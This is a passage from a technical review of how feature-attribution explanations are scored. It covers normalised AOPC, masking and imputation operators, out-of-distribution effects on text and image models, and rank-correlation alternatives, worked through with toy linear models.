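$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lower}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{upper}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lower}}}$$

This is the version in the paper's algorithm. The displayed equation has the upper limit in the numerator instead, which looks like a mistake because it would make every score zero or negative. With the algorithm's formula, the true attributions of both linear models get the best possible scores, a normalised comprehensiveness of 1 and a normalised sufficiency of 0.

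Other papers correct masking scores differently. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides the drop in confidence by the original confidence. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) takes the difference between the scores from masking the least important features first and masking the most important first, so a random ranking scores near zero. A third option, mentioned earlier, is to divide by the score of a random ranking. The linear models provide a simple test of all three corrections, because a good correction should give two perfect explanations the same score.

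| Correction (calculated) | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None (comprehensiveness) | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Divide by original output | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Divide by average random ranking | 1.20 | 1.44 |
| Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Normalised AOPC | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Dividing by the original output doesn't change either score because both models start at 1.0. A random ranking averages 0.625 on both, so dividing by it doesn't help either, and the subtraction widens the gap. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, removes features in equal percentages so that every document takes the same number of steps. Both toy models already take four steps, so that wouldn't change their scores.

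Normalised AOPC is the only one of these corrections that passes, but it has two problems. If a model gives all four features a weight of 0.25, every ranking scores 0.625, so the upper and lower limits coincide and the formula divides zero by zero. The same Shapley values can also look more faithful on one model than on another, even after normalising gives both models the same limits. The Shapley ranking has a normalised comprehensiveness of 1.00 on the OR model and (0.85 − 0.65) / 0.275 = 0.73 on the AND model.

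### Searching for the limits

For a short text, a computer can try every order of the features. Four features have 24 orders and twelve have about 479 million. Edin and colleagues say this takes N! runs of the model for N features, but a careful program needs far fewer. A masked text depends only on which words are missing, so a twelve-word text has 4,096 masked versions, and the program can run the model once on each and store the outputs. The number of versions doubles with each extra word, so exhaustive search is infeasible for a text of a hundred words.

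Longer texts need an approximation called beam search, a method from *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022), which used it to look for the best-scoring explanation. To find the upper limit, the program masks each feature on its own and keeps the B options with the largest drops. It then extends each option with each remaining feature in turn, adds the new drop to the running total, and keeps the B largest totals, repeating this until every feature is masked. A second run that keeps the smallest totals finds the lower limit.

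Beam search can miss the limit if the beam is too small. In the OR model, masking any single feature leaves the output unchanged, so a search with a beam size of one must pick its first feature arbitrarily. If it picks x₃, it will mask x₄ next for a gain of 0.3 and finish with an average of 0.4, instead of the true limit of 0.6. Edin and colleagues therefore start with a beam size of one and double it until the limits stop changing.

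Beam search takes about B × N² runs of the model, against N for ordinary AOPC. With a beam of five, searching a text with 100 features took about a minute for BERT on an A100, a data-center graphics processor, and a text with 512 tokens took about ten minutes. The limits do not depend on the attribution method, so one search per text works for every method being tested. A beam of five was enough for most datasets, but the classifiers for AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, needed a beam of 1,000. The median article has 37 words, so a typical search takes over a million runs. Edin and colleagues suspect that several words must be removed together before these models change their output, as in the OR model, but they haven't tested this.

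### What normalising changed

The first version of the paper, from August 2024, covered six sentiment classifiers. The published version, from July 2025, covers twelve models, eight attribution methods and five datasets. The models are fine-tuned versions of BERT, RoBERTa, the smaller DistilBERT, and GPT-2. The datasets are AG-News, three sets of reviews, and SNLI, where the task is to classify how two sentences relate logically.

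An exhaustive search on 339 Yelp reviews, most of them four to seven words long, put the upper limit of AOPC at around 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier and 0.8 for a BERT classifier. An AOPC of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, though. The RoBERTa model was trained on long film reviews from IMDB and the BERT model on Yelp reviews, so the test reviews were much less like the RoBERTa model's training data.

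Edin and colleagues tested whether normalising matters in practice by ranking the models and the methods with and without it, then computing Kendall's rank correlation between the two versions of each ranking. A value of 1 means that the order stayed the same.

| Dataset (longer texts) | Comprehensiveness, order of models | Comprehensiveness, order of methods | Sufficiency, order of models | Sufficiency, order of methods |
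|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

They conclude that normalising changes the order of models more than the order of methods on every dataset. The table mostly supports this, but on SNLI the order of models by sufficiency didn't change, while the order of methods did. On SST-2, the two correlations for comprehensiveness are nearly equal. The most striking figure, 0.25 for AG-News, comes from only three models. For the three sets of longer reviews, normalising seems to change the order of models a lot for sufficiency and only a little for comprehensiveness.

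The order of methods is more stable because, on a single text, normalising subtracts the same number from every method's score and divides by the same number, so no method can overtake another. The order can change only when scores are averaged over many texts, because normalising gives more weight to texts with a narrow range between the limits. Edin and colleagues say that researchers can skip normalising if they only want to rank methods on one model, but add that they have not tested enough models and tasks to rule out exceptions.

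They also found that normalising mattered more for short texts. They attribute this to long texts containing many words that don't affect the model's output, so masking them adds steps at which nothing changes. Suppose a model relies equally on four words. In a five-word text, the limits are 0.5 and 0.7. In a text of 132 words, the median length in their IMDB sample, the limits are about 0.02 and 0.99, so normalising hardly changes the scores. This can't be the full explanation, because some scores on long texts still changed a good deal.

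The clearest example of a gap that normalising does not close comes from DecompX, a method that tracks each token's contribution through all the layers of the network. It was the best method on longer Yelp reviews for two classifiers trained on IMDB. Its comprehensiveness was 0.63 on BERT and 0.29 on RoBERTa before normalising, and 0.75 and 0.44 after, so the gap only narrowed from 0.34 to 0.31.

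Edin and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa combines words in ways that violate the assumptions of current attribution methods, such as feature independence. If so, the explanations really are worse for RoBERTa. But the Shapley ranking also lost points on the AND model after normalising, and it would be odd to call Shapley values an unfaithful account of AND. The upper limit for RoBERTa might also be unrealistically high if the search found a few masked texts on which the model behaves erratically. The experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

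### The studies in question

Edin and colleagues list eleven studies that compared AOPC across models, and they think the findings may be misleading. Five tested ways of training models to be more interpretable, for instance by making them robust to attacks: Chen and Ji (2020), Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), Bhalla and colleagues (2023), Li and colleagues (2023) and Xie and colleagues (2024). Liu and colleagues (2022) and Resck and colleagues (2024) worked on models that learn to explain, and Sekhon and colleagues (2023) on an architecture meant to explain itself. The remaining three examined explanations in different settings, such as unfamiliar data. They are Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), Nielsen and colleagues (2023) on robust and non-robust image models, and *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021).

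The same objection applies to Yoo and Qi's comparison of BERT and RoBERTa, which is not on the list. Edin and colleagues used public classifiers to show that the order of models can change. They did not repeat any of the eleven studies with normalised scores, so it is unknown which of the eleven conclusions would hold. Evidence from longer reviews suggests that a claim about sufficiency is more at risk than one about comprehensiveness.

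### Limits from masked inputs

Normalising removes differences of scale, but it still depends on how each model responds to masked text, because the search finds the limits by running the model on masked inputs. For a twelve-word text, the original AOPC score requires twelve masked versions, while exhaustive search covers all 4,096.

A small change to f₁ shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the model keeps its weights but outputs 0 when x₃ alone is missing, an input that never occurs in its training data. The true ranking masks x₃ last, so it never produces this input, and its comprehensiveness stays at 0.75. The search does produce it. Masking x₃ first now causes a drop of 1.0, which raises the upper limit from 0.75 to 0.825. The lower limit also rises, from 0.50 to 0.525, because the cheapest order can no longer begin with x₃. The normalised score of the true ranking falls from 1.00 to

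$$\frac{0.75 - 0.525}{0.825 - 0.525} = 0.75$$

The model behaves exactly as before on every ordinary input and the explanation hasn't changed, but the score falls by a quarter. In this case the odd response didn't affect the raw score, and only affected the result through normalisation.

If an explanation should cover what the model does with damaged inputs, the old weights no longer describe the altered model completely, because it depends on x₃ in a new way. But information about damaged inputs is little help to a doctor who wants to know how the model processed an intact scan.

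We don't know how often this happens in real models. On a RoBERTa sentiment classifier, the ordering that Zhou and Shah found by search had a comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME and 0.218 for a random ranking. They considered whether the search had found an adversarial attack on the model rather than an explanation of it, and found no strong evidence that it had. LIME's score is also close enough to the optimum that the limit doesn't look like an anomaly. But this result comes from one classifier, and Zhou and Shah deleted words, whereas Edin and colleagues replaced them with mask tokens.

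Zhou and Shah went further, concluding that if the score measures quality, researchers might as well use the best-scoring ranking as the explanation. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, take this approach with image classifiers by training a second network to produce rankings that optimise a masking score directly. They also prove that the best ranking picks out the best set of features at every size, provided that each best set contains the smaller ones. This condition fails if, for example, "good" is the most damaging single word to mask but "superb" and "wonderful" are the most damaging pair. No ranking can then have both the best first word and the best first two words, so even the highest-scoring ranking is a compromise. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, are wary of optimising these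 scores. They cite work by Wang and Wang (2024) in which the rankings that change a prediction most do not serve the purpose of an explanation, which is to reflect how the model behaves.

Scores can depend heavily on which token replaces the masked words. GPT-2 has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues used its end-of-text token. On SNLI, the model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency were about the same, so masking the supposedly important words first changed the output no more than masking them last. They suspect that end-of-text tokens in the middle of a sentence quickly make the input unfamiliar to the model, so the output changes even when the masked words are unimportant. Normalising the scores can't correct for this, because the search for their upper and lower limits uses the same token.

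## What does a model do with an input whose features have been removed?

Training adjusts a model until its outputs fit the training examples. Many functions can fit the same examples and still disagree about other inputs, including inputs with features missing. Take an invented set of film reviews in which "superb" and "wonderful" always appear together. Let x₁ and x₂ equal 1 when the two words are present and 0 when they are absent. The correct output is 1 for reviews with both words and 0 for reviews with neither. The model

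$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

makes no errors as long as w₁ + w₂ = 1. Masking "superb" produces an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, which never occurs in training, and the output is then w₂. The data allow w₂ to be any number.

The random starting weights partly determine what the model outputs for a masked input. Because x₁ and x₂ are always equal in training, each training step changes both weights by the same amount. Weights that start at (0, 0) end at (0.5, 0.5), and weights that start at (0.6, −0.2) end at (0.9, 0.1). The training settings and architecture also matter. A penalty on squared weights favors an equal split wherever the weights start, and a model that outputs the larger of x₁ and x₂ fits the reviews just as well.

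| Model | Output with both words | Output without "superb" | Occlusion score of "superb" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, started at (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weighted sum, started at (0.6, −0.2) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Larger of x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### What people expect an attribution to show

It isn't obvious that this makes the scores wrong. A common objection to masking is that nobody can tell whether performance fell because information was missing or because the input was unfamiliar. Hase, Xie and Bansal, in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out that there is no such ambiguity for a single trained model. Someone replaced the features, and this changed the output. If the training data had included masked inputs, we would be talking about a different model. They therefore offer another argument, which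 runs roughly as follows:

1. People expect a feature attribution to show how the model has learned to treat features as evidence for or against a decision.
2. An attribution meets this expectation only if it reflects what the data and the training algorithm did to the model, and not the random seed or the designer's settings.
3. Masked inputs contain values that never occurred in training, so the data could not teach the model how to respond to them. (The shift that Crothers and colleagues later measured in the representations of masked texts fits this premise.)
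4. The response therefore depends heavily on the random seed and the model prior, meaning the preferences built into the model's design and training settings.

Attributions and masking scores for an ordinary model therefore don't measure what people expect them to. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

Their example is a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word always leaves the same input, one mask token, which the sentiment data never contained. Suppose the model gives "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If one training run gives the mask token 0.60, the occlusion score of "superb" is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. If another run gives it 0.20, the score is 0.75, although nothing the model learned about "superb" has changed.

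The second premise is probably the weakest. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that random seeds also affect predictions on ordinary inputs, so they can only argue that masking makes predictions depend too much on the seed. The first premise is a claim about the typical person who has heard that attributions identify "important" features, and Hase and colleagues offer no survey to support it. The third needs a qualification for BERT, whose original training on general text included mask tokens. They count an input as out-of-distribution if it differs from the data used for the later, task-specific training.

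### Five ways of removing a word

If unfamiliar inputs are the trouble, some removal operators may cause less of it than others. Hase and colleagues compared five:

- Deletion closes the gap, so the words after it move to earlier positions.
- The mask token fills the gap with a placeholder.
- The zero vector replaces the word's numerical representation with zeros.
- Attention masking stops the rest of the network from using the word, while the remaining words keep their positions.
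- Imputation uses a language model to propose plausible words for the gap and combines the classifier's outputs over ten proposals.

One study trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers with ten random seeds each on SNLI and SST-2, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the input tokens at random. It treated a smaller drop in accuracy as a sign that the masked texts were more familiar to the model.

Attention masking and the mask token did best. The better of the two beat the third-best operator by up to 1.61 percentage points on SNLI and 2.42 on SST-2 with BERT, and by up to 5.48 and 4.72 points with RoBERTa. On SST-2, the zero vector was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token for BERT, and deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than attention masking for RoBERTa. Because these gaps differ between the two encoders, changing the operator could change which encoder looks better.

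Accuracy with imputation was regularly more than 10 points below accuracy with the best operator. This is odd if accuracy measures familiarity, because imputation puts real words in plausible places. A likely explanation is that the new words sometimes change the correct answer. If a language model turns "a truly moving film" into "a truly boring film", a good classifier should change its prediction. Accuracy therefore falls both when a text is unfamiliar and when the replacement changes the correct answer, and the experiment can't separate the two.

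### Training on masked texts

Hase and colleagues found that changing the model had a larger effect. In what they call counterfactual training, every batch contains each text twice with the same label, once complete and once with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. This lowered test accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. For BERT on SNLI, it raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of operator then made almost no difference. The only clear difference left was 2.23 points between attention masking and the zero vector, with 80% of tokens removed.

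In the toy models, this training removes the differences caused by the seed but not those caused by the architecture. Suppose the training data also includes every positive review with one of its two words removed at random, and training minimizes the squared error. Both weighted sums then end at weights of (0.6, 0.6) regardless of their starting weights, so they now output 1.2 instead of 1 for the complete reviews. The model that takes the larger value still outputs 1 for every positive review, masked or not.

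Masking scores also changed. The table shows BERT's results on SNLI, in percentage points. Anchors looks for a few words that are enough to preserve the prediction. Random search tries many random sets of words and keeps the one with the best score.

| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, counterfactual training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, counterfactual training |
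|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 | 82.18 | 75.34 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 | 34.01 | 43.22 |
| Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 | 55.72 | 48.86 |
| Random search | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |

Most scores got worse. Hase and colleagues attribute this to how easy it is, when inputs are unfamiliar, to find sets of words that push a model's confidence to 0 or 1. But integrated gradients improved on both measures, and Anchors lost its lead over LIME on sufficiency. The researchers warn against preferring ordinary models because those models seem easier to explain, since their better scores may come from unintended behavior.

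Hase and colleagues' confidence intervals offer indirect evidence about the influence of the seed. The intervals for comprehensiveness cover variation over both seeds and texts, and they are narrower after counterfactual training in 39 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset in the main results. But lower scores may vary less, and the intervals for sufficiency don't show the same pattern. Hase and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their training removes all influence of the seed and prior. Counterfactual training also produces a new model, as do benchmarks that retrain models for evaluation, so it can't be used to explain a decision that an ordinary model has already made.

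### Holes in a photograph

Removing features from images is harder because a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture, needs a value for every pixel. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman et al., 2022) compares one such network, ResNet-50, with a vision transformer, ViT-S. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each into a token that records the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so an experimenter can drop a patch without replacing it.

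Jain and colleagues removed 16 × 16-pixel patches from photographs by blacking them out for the ResNet and dropping their tokens for the transformer. As more patches were blacked out, the ResNet increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter of the image removed, most of its predictions had little to do with the original subject, even when the least relevant patches were removed first. They call this error missingness bias, meaning that the marks left by removal influence the prediction. The transformer usually kept its prediction or switched to something related, such as "sea slug" for a flatworm.

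The main comparison changes the architecture and the operator together. In a separate test, the transformer also received blacked-out patches and showed much less bias than the ResNet, but more than when its tokens were dropped, so the architecture and the operator both contribute. Filling the masked patches with the dataset's average color or with random colors affected the ResNet much as black did. Blurring reduced the bias but left information behind, and Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognize the subjects of completely blurred images.

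The bias affects attributions as well as their scores. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight fill colors, and the resulting explanations agreed with one another barely more than random ones did. They then masked the top-ranked patches according to four rankings: the model's own LIME explanation, one from the same architecture trained with another seed, one from the other architecture, and a random ranking. On the ResNet, all four changed predictions at about the same rate. On the transformer, masking by the model's own explanation changed predictions most often, followed by the explanation from the same architecture with another seed. After Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet with half the patches missing, masking by its own explanation also changed predictions most often.

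### Random masking as a control

Any useful attribution should beat a random ranking. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends including a random ranking as a lower reference point and the best ordering found by brute-force search as an upper one. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) masked individual pixels for VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and compared random masking with several attribution methods. At first, random masking lowered the model's output faster than masking based on Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of an image.

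Wang and Wang suspected that the shape of the holes was responsible. Random masking scatters isolated dots over the picture, whereas Grad-CAM removes connected areas. The three methods that scored best also tended to pick isolated pixels. To test this, they selected the top 15,000 to 30,000 of about 50,000 pixels according to Grad-CAM and masked pixels at random within that selection. This beat both ordinary Grad-CAM masking and fully random masking. Its advantage peaked when roughly half the selected pixels were masked and disappeared when all of them were, because the holes were then the same as Grad-CAM's.

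So location and shape both matter, and a method can raise its score by scattering the features it selects. Wang and Wang acknowledge that they couldn't change location and shape independently. But the control is easy to run, and an attribution that fails to beat it gives no grounds for comparing two models.

### Measuring how well an operator works

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, turned random masking into a measure of the operator itself. Their score, R-OMS (reference out-of-model-scope), tracks the probability of the originally predicted class c while regions disappear in random order:

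$$\text{R-OMS} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=0}^{n} f_c(x \text{ without the first } s \text{ regions in order } \pi)\right]$$

Here n is the number of regions and the average runs over random orders π. A high score means the model can still use what remains of the image. Blücher and colleagues take a high score as a sign that the model's outputs on the masked images are reliable.

Blücher and colleagues tested two ResNet-50 models that had been trained differently. When they filled the missing regions with the dataset's average color, the standard model's confidence dropped quickly, while the other model still confidently predicted the correct class for heavily masked images. The second model had been trained on many artificially altered images, and they think this taught it to ignore patches of constant color.

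Imputation with a diffusion model, which generates plausible content for the gaps, had the highest R-OMS on both networks. Its results were also close to those from dropping tokens in a vision transformer. Filling the gaps with pieces of other photographs did badly because the pieces don't match the rest of the image. R-OMS varied most with the choice of fill, by 0.188 on the paper's measure of spread, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the model and 0.037 for the shape of the regions.

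The operator also affects which attribution method ranks highest. When Blücher and colleagues masked the most important regions first, integrated gradients ranked first of three methods with pieces of other photographs as the fill, and last with diffusion. Across 40 combinations of fill, region size and model, this masking order gave 17 different rankings of a larger set of methods, and masking the least important regions first gave 23. The area between the curves from the two masking orders, a measure Samek and colleagues had already described, gave only 7, and the remaining disagreements were mostly among low-ranked methods. This makes the area useful for comparing methods, although *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) found it less consistent when testing more methods and operators.

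It doesn't solve the problem of comparing models, since perfect explanations of the two weighted sums in the previous section still got different scores. Blücher and colleagues say that the best possible score is always 1, but this is the maximum over all conceivable models, and the best possible score for a particular model may be much lower.

### Removing information without making the input strange

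An operator that removed nothing would score extremely well on R-OMS, because the original class would keep its probability. Picard and colleagues therefore measured how much information an operator removes by recording how far the strength of the model's raw class scores fell. They also measured how unfamiliar the altered image is, using the distance between the model's internal representation of it and that of the nearest familiar image (Deep-kNN with k = 1). They tested 11 operators, which added noise, filled regions with a constant, shuffled or averaged nearby pixels, or kept only certain frequencies of the image.

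None of the 11 operators did well on both measures. Those that removed more information also produced stranger images. For most of the operators, even an image made entirely of replacement pixels, which was meant to be blank, led the model to predict some class with confidence.

The way a feature is removed can change which feature ranks as more important, even for a linear model. Let f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4. Replacing a feature with zero lowers the output by 2 for x₁ and by 4 for x₂, so x₂ ranks higher. Adding the same amount of noise to either feature changes the output twice as much for x₁, so x₁ ranks higher. Picard and colleagues prove that setting features to zero makes occlusion and integrated gradients optimal for linear models, while adding uniform noise makes plain gradients optimal. Blücher and colleagues found a related advantage on real images, where Shapley values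 scored best when they used the same fill as the test.

Some benchmarks look stable only because their images are unlike the training data throughout the test. The insertion test starts with a fully masked image and restores the most important pixels first. Its ranking of methods changed little across masking operators, but Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of its score came from images far from the training data. The deletion test masks the most important pixels first. Most of its score came from more familiar images, but its rankings depended heavily on the operator. Møller and colleagues follow the standard practice of using a different operator for each test, with zeros for deletion and a blurred image for insertion. Under their definitions, the areas under the two curves would add up to 1 if the operator were the same, so the second score would add no information.

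Inpainting may keep masked inputs closer to the training data, but it can also put back what the experimenter removed. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. When the experimenter removes the snow, an image generator uses the rest of the picture to fill the gap with more snow. When the experimenter removes the dog, the generator fills that gap with snow too, which adds evidence for "husky".

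In the toy reviews, "wonderful" and "superb" always occur together, so a perfect imputer given "wonderful" without "superb" will always restore "superb". Every input then looks like the training data, and all three models output 1. This removes the models' disagreement from the scores, but it also removes any information about which word each model uses.

### Can one operator be neutral for two models?

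Picard and colleagues conclude that a masking operator should depend on the model. They search for an image that brings the activations feeding a network's final layer as close to zero as possible, so that the class scores come only from constants in that layer. They then fill the masked regions with pieces of this image. This method removed information with less distribution shift than the 11 other operators. The images look very different across models, and they say that no single image can contain zero information for every model.

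Two particular models might still share a neutral fill value. With a single feature, they may not. If one model predicts "positive" when x is above 0.5 and another when x is above 0.2, a fill of 0.5 is neutral for the first but counts as positive evidence for the second. With more features, there are more ways for two models to share a neutral input. For example, the models x₁ + x₂ − 1 and x₁ − x₂ both output zero at (0.5, 0.5). One could search in the same way for an image that is neutral for two networks at once.

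A masking test reaches a completely blank image only at its last step. The earlier steps mix pieces of the blank with pieces of the photograph, and two models may respond to the mixture differently. When Blücher and colleagues tested two ResNets, patches of constant color barely disturbed one and badly disturbed the other. Giving each model its own blank has a different drawback, because the models then receive different inputs and the constants in their final layers may still favor different classes.

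Imputation based only on the data would at least treat both models alike. But it would be neutral only in that it fills each masked region with what usually appears there, such as more snow in the husky image.

### The model's own behavior

One could reply that a model's response to a damaged input is still its own behavior, so an attribution that predicts this response correctly is accurate. Hase and colleagues grant much of this when they say that nothing is ambiguous for a single trained model. The reply is right whenever we care about the damaged inputs themselves. If dirt may cover part of a camera lens, an engineer needs to know that dark patches make the ResNet predict "crossword puzzle". Someone defending a text filter needs to know what happens when users leave out words. In these cases, the removal operator should imitate the expected damage, and there is no reason to look for a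 neutral one.

It also holds for a developer who wants to know how two versions of a model differ. The weighted sum with weights (0.9, 0.1) depends more on "superb" than the one with (0.5, 0.5), and this difference will matter when a review contains only one of the two words.

The reply is much less helpful to a doctor with an intact scan, because the model's response to gray squares may not have affected the diagnosis. It also doesn't justify ranking the two ResNets by the faithfulness of their explanations, since their different responses to patches of constant color would still affect the scores.

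## Can rank correlation with confidence changes make scores comparable?

The scores discussed so far run into trouble because they mask many features at once. At the end of the first version of their paper, Crothers and colleagues suggested masking one feature at a time and checking whether the attribution ranks the features in the same order as the changes in confidence. They gave no formula and didn't try the idea on their eight classifiers. A simple version has four steps:

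1. Compute the attribution φ for an input x with K features, and record the model's confidence f(x) in the class it predicts.
2. Mask feature i alone, run the model again, and record the drop Δᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i). Do this for every feature.
3. Rank the features by φᵢ, and separately by Δᵢ.
4. Compute the correlation between the two rankings, and average it over many inputs.

If no features are tied, Spearman's rank correlation is

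$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{K} d_i^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of feature i. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and random rankings average 0.

In an invented example, two models get the same attributions, but model B reacts to masking only a tenth as strongly as model A.

| Feature | Attribution (both models) | Drop, model A | Drop, model B |
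|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The order is the same in every column, so ρ = 1 on both models. If the effects of masking added up, comprehensiveness averaged over all the steps would be 0.41 for model A and 0.041 for model B. If the attribution swapped two features with neighboring ranks, two of the rank differences would be 1 and −1, and ρ would be 1 − 12/60 = 0.8 on both models, whether the swap affected the top two features or the bottom two.

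### What the method gains

A single mask usually changes a text much less than the other tests do. One mask covers about 1% of an average Wikipedia comment (97 tokens), whereas comments whose BERT prediction flipped had typically lost about 67% of their tokens. The test also avoids blank inputs. Crothers and colleagues warn that a model's outputs for very short or empty texts are hard to predict and may favor one class even when the training data are balanced.

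Rank correlation also tests every attribution method on the same masked inputs, unlike AOPC. The K masked texts depend only on the original text, so the experimenter can reuse the model's outputs on them for every method.

Ranking also removes a constant effect of the mask token. If a mask token raises model A's confidence by 0.16 wherever it appears, the four drops become 0.14, 0.04, −0.06 and −0.11, but their order stays the same and ρ is still 1. An effect that depends on position, such as a stronger one at the start of a sentence, wouldn't cancel.

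Differences in calibration also matter less. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Crothers and colleagues name calibration as one reason AOPC can't be compared across models. Since f(x) is the same for every drop, ranking features by their drops is the same as ranking the masked texts from lowest confidence to highest. Any strictly increasing transformation of the output preserves that order, so using log-odds instead of probabilities doesn't change ρ.

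This covers temperature scaling in a two-class model. Temperature scaling divides the raw class scores by a constant T before converting them into probabilities, which makes the model more or less confident without changing its predictions. With more than two classes, the scaling can change the ranks. Suppose the raw scores for three classes are (1, 0, 0) after masking one feature and (1, 0.5, −9) after masking another, and the model originally predicted the first class.

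| Temperature | Confidence without feature 1 | Confidence without feature 2 | Larger drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | Feature 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.73 | Feature 2 |

An experimenter can avoid this by measuring the difference between the raw scores of two fixed classes, since dividing by T doesn't change the order of those differences. But the attribution would then have to explain the same difference.

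The method also passes the earlier test with two weighted sums. Their true weights get ρ = 1 on both models, even though one model puts most of its weight on a single feature. Normalized AOPC was the only earlier correction that passed, but it required a search over many masked inputs, while rank correlation needs K + 1 runs of the model.

However, ρ ignores the size of the scores. If attributions are supposed to predict drops in confidence, model B's are at least ten times too large, but they still get a perfect score. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed a condition that compares sizes across models. In Subhash and colleagues' wording, if removing a feature lowers one model's output at least as much as another's, the feature's attribution must be at least as high for the first model. Doubling all of model B's attributions would violate this condition without changing ρ.

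Rank correlation ignores the size of confidence drops, so a drop of 0.00003 counts as much as a drop of 0.3. Disturbing the most important stop barely changed the output of the randomly initialized route planner mentioned earlier, but the planner's explanations could still get a perfect rank correlation. That score may be right for the explanations, but calling the two planners equally interpretable would be misleading.

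### Related measures

Researchers had already proposed several measures of this kind, and Subhash and colleagues put many of them into a common notation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) correlated attributions with the effects of removing features one at a time:

$$\operatorname{corr}_{i}\big(\phi_i,\; f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i})\big)$$

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola worked with self-explaining networks, which compute a set of concepts from the input, multiply each concept by a coefficient, and combine the results. The coefficients serve as the explanation. The researchers removed a concept by setting its coefficient to zero, so the network never received a masked input. But if the network only adds up its terms, removing a concept lowers the output by exactly the coefficient times the concept's value. The test then compares the coefficients with those same coefficients multiplied by the concepts'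 values, so it can hardly fail when the values are all similar.

Bhatt and colleagues (2020) masked random sets of features instead of single ones. Their faithfulness correlation uses sets S of a fixed size n:

$$\operatorname{corr}_{|S|=n}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S})\Big)$$

Masking several features at once can detect a feature that only matters when another is missing. It also makes sense for images, where a single pixel may have almost no effect. But masking larger sets produces less familiar inputs, which Crothers and colleagues were trying to avoid. The usual version uses a Pearson correlation, which compares values instead of ranks. In the worked example, this correlation is 0.99 for both models. It stays the same if all the confidence drops shrink by the same factor, but it can change if the drops are measured in log-odds instead of probabilities.

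Nguyen and Martínez (2020) returned to single features and ranks, but replaced each feature with randomly sampled values and ignored the signs of the attributions:

$$\operatorname{Spearman}_{i}\Big(|\phi_i|,\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x), f(x_{\setminus i}))\big]\Big)$$

The loss 𝓛 measures how much the output changes, and the expectation averages over the sampled values, so the result depends less on any one replacement. But ignoring signs can change the ranking when the replacement is a mask token. In the example where the token raised confidence by 0.16, the absolute changes are 0.14, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.11. Their order no longer matches the order of the attributions, and ρ falls from 1 to 0.2.

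Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), compared attention weights with leave-one-out changes using Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

C is the number of feature pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. If two rankings of four features differ only by a swap of two neighbors, then C = 5 and D = 1, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67, while ρ = 0.8. Because the two coefficients can give different values for the same rankings, a comparison between models should use the same one throughout.

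Sensitivity-n, from Ancona and colleagues (2017), is much stricter. It requires the attributions of every set of n features to add up to the drop from masking that set:

$$\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i = f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S}) \quad \text{for every } S \text{ with } |S|=n$$

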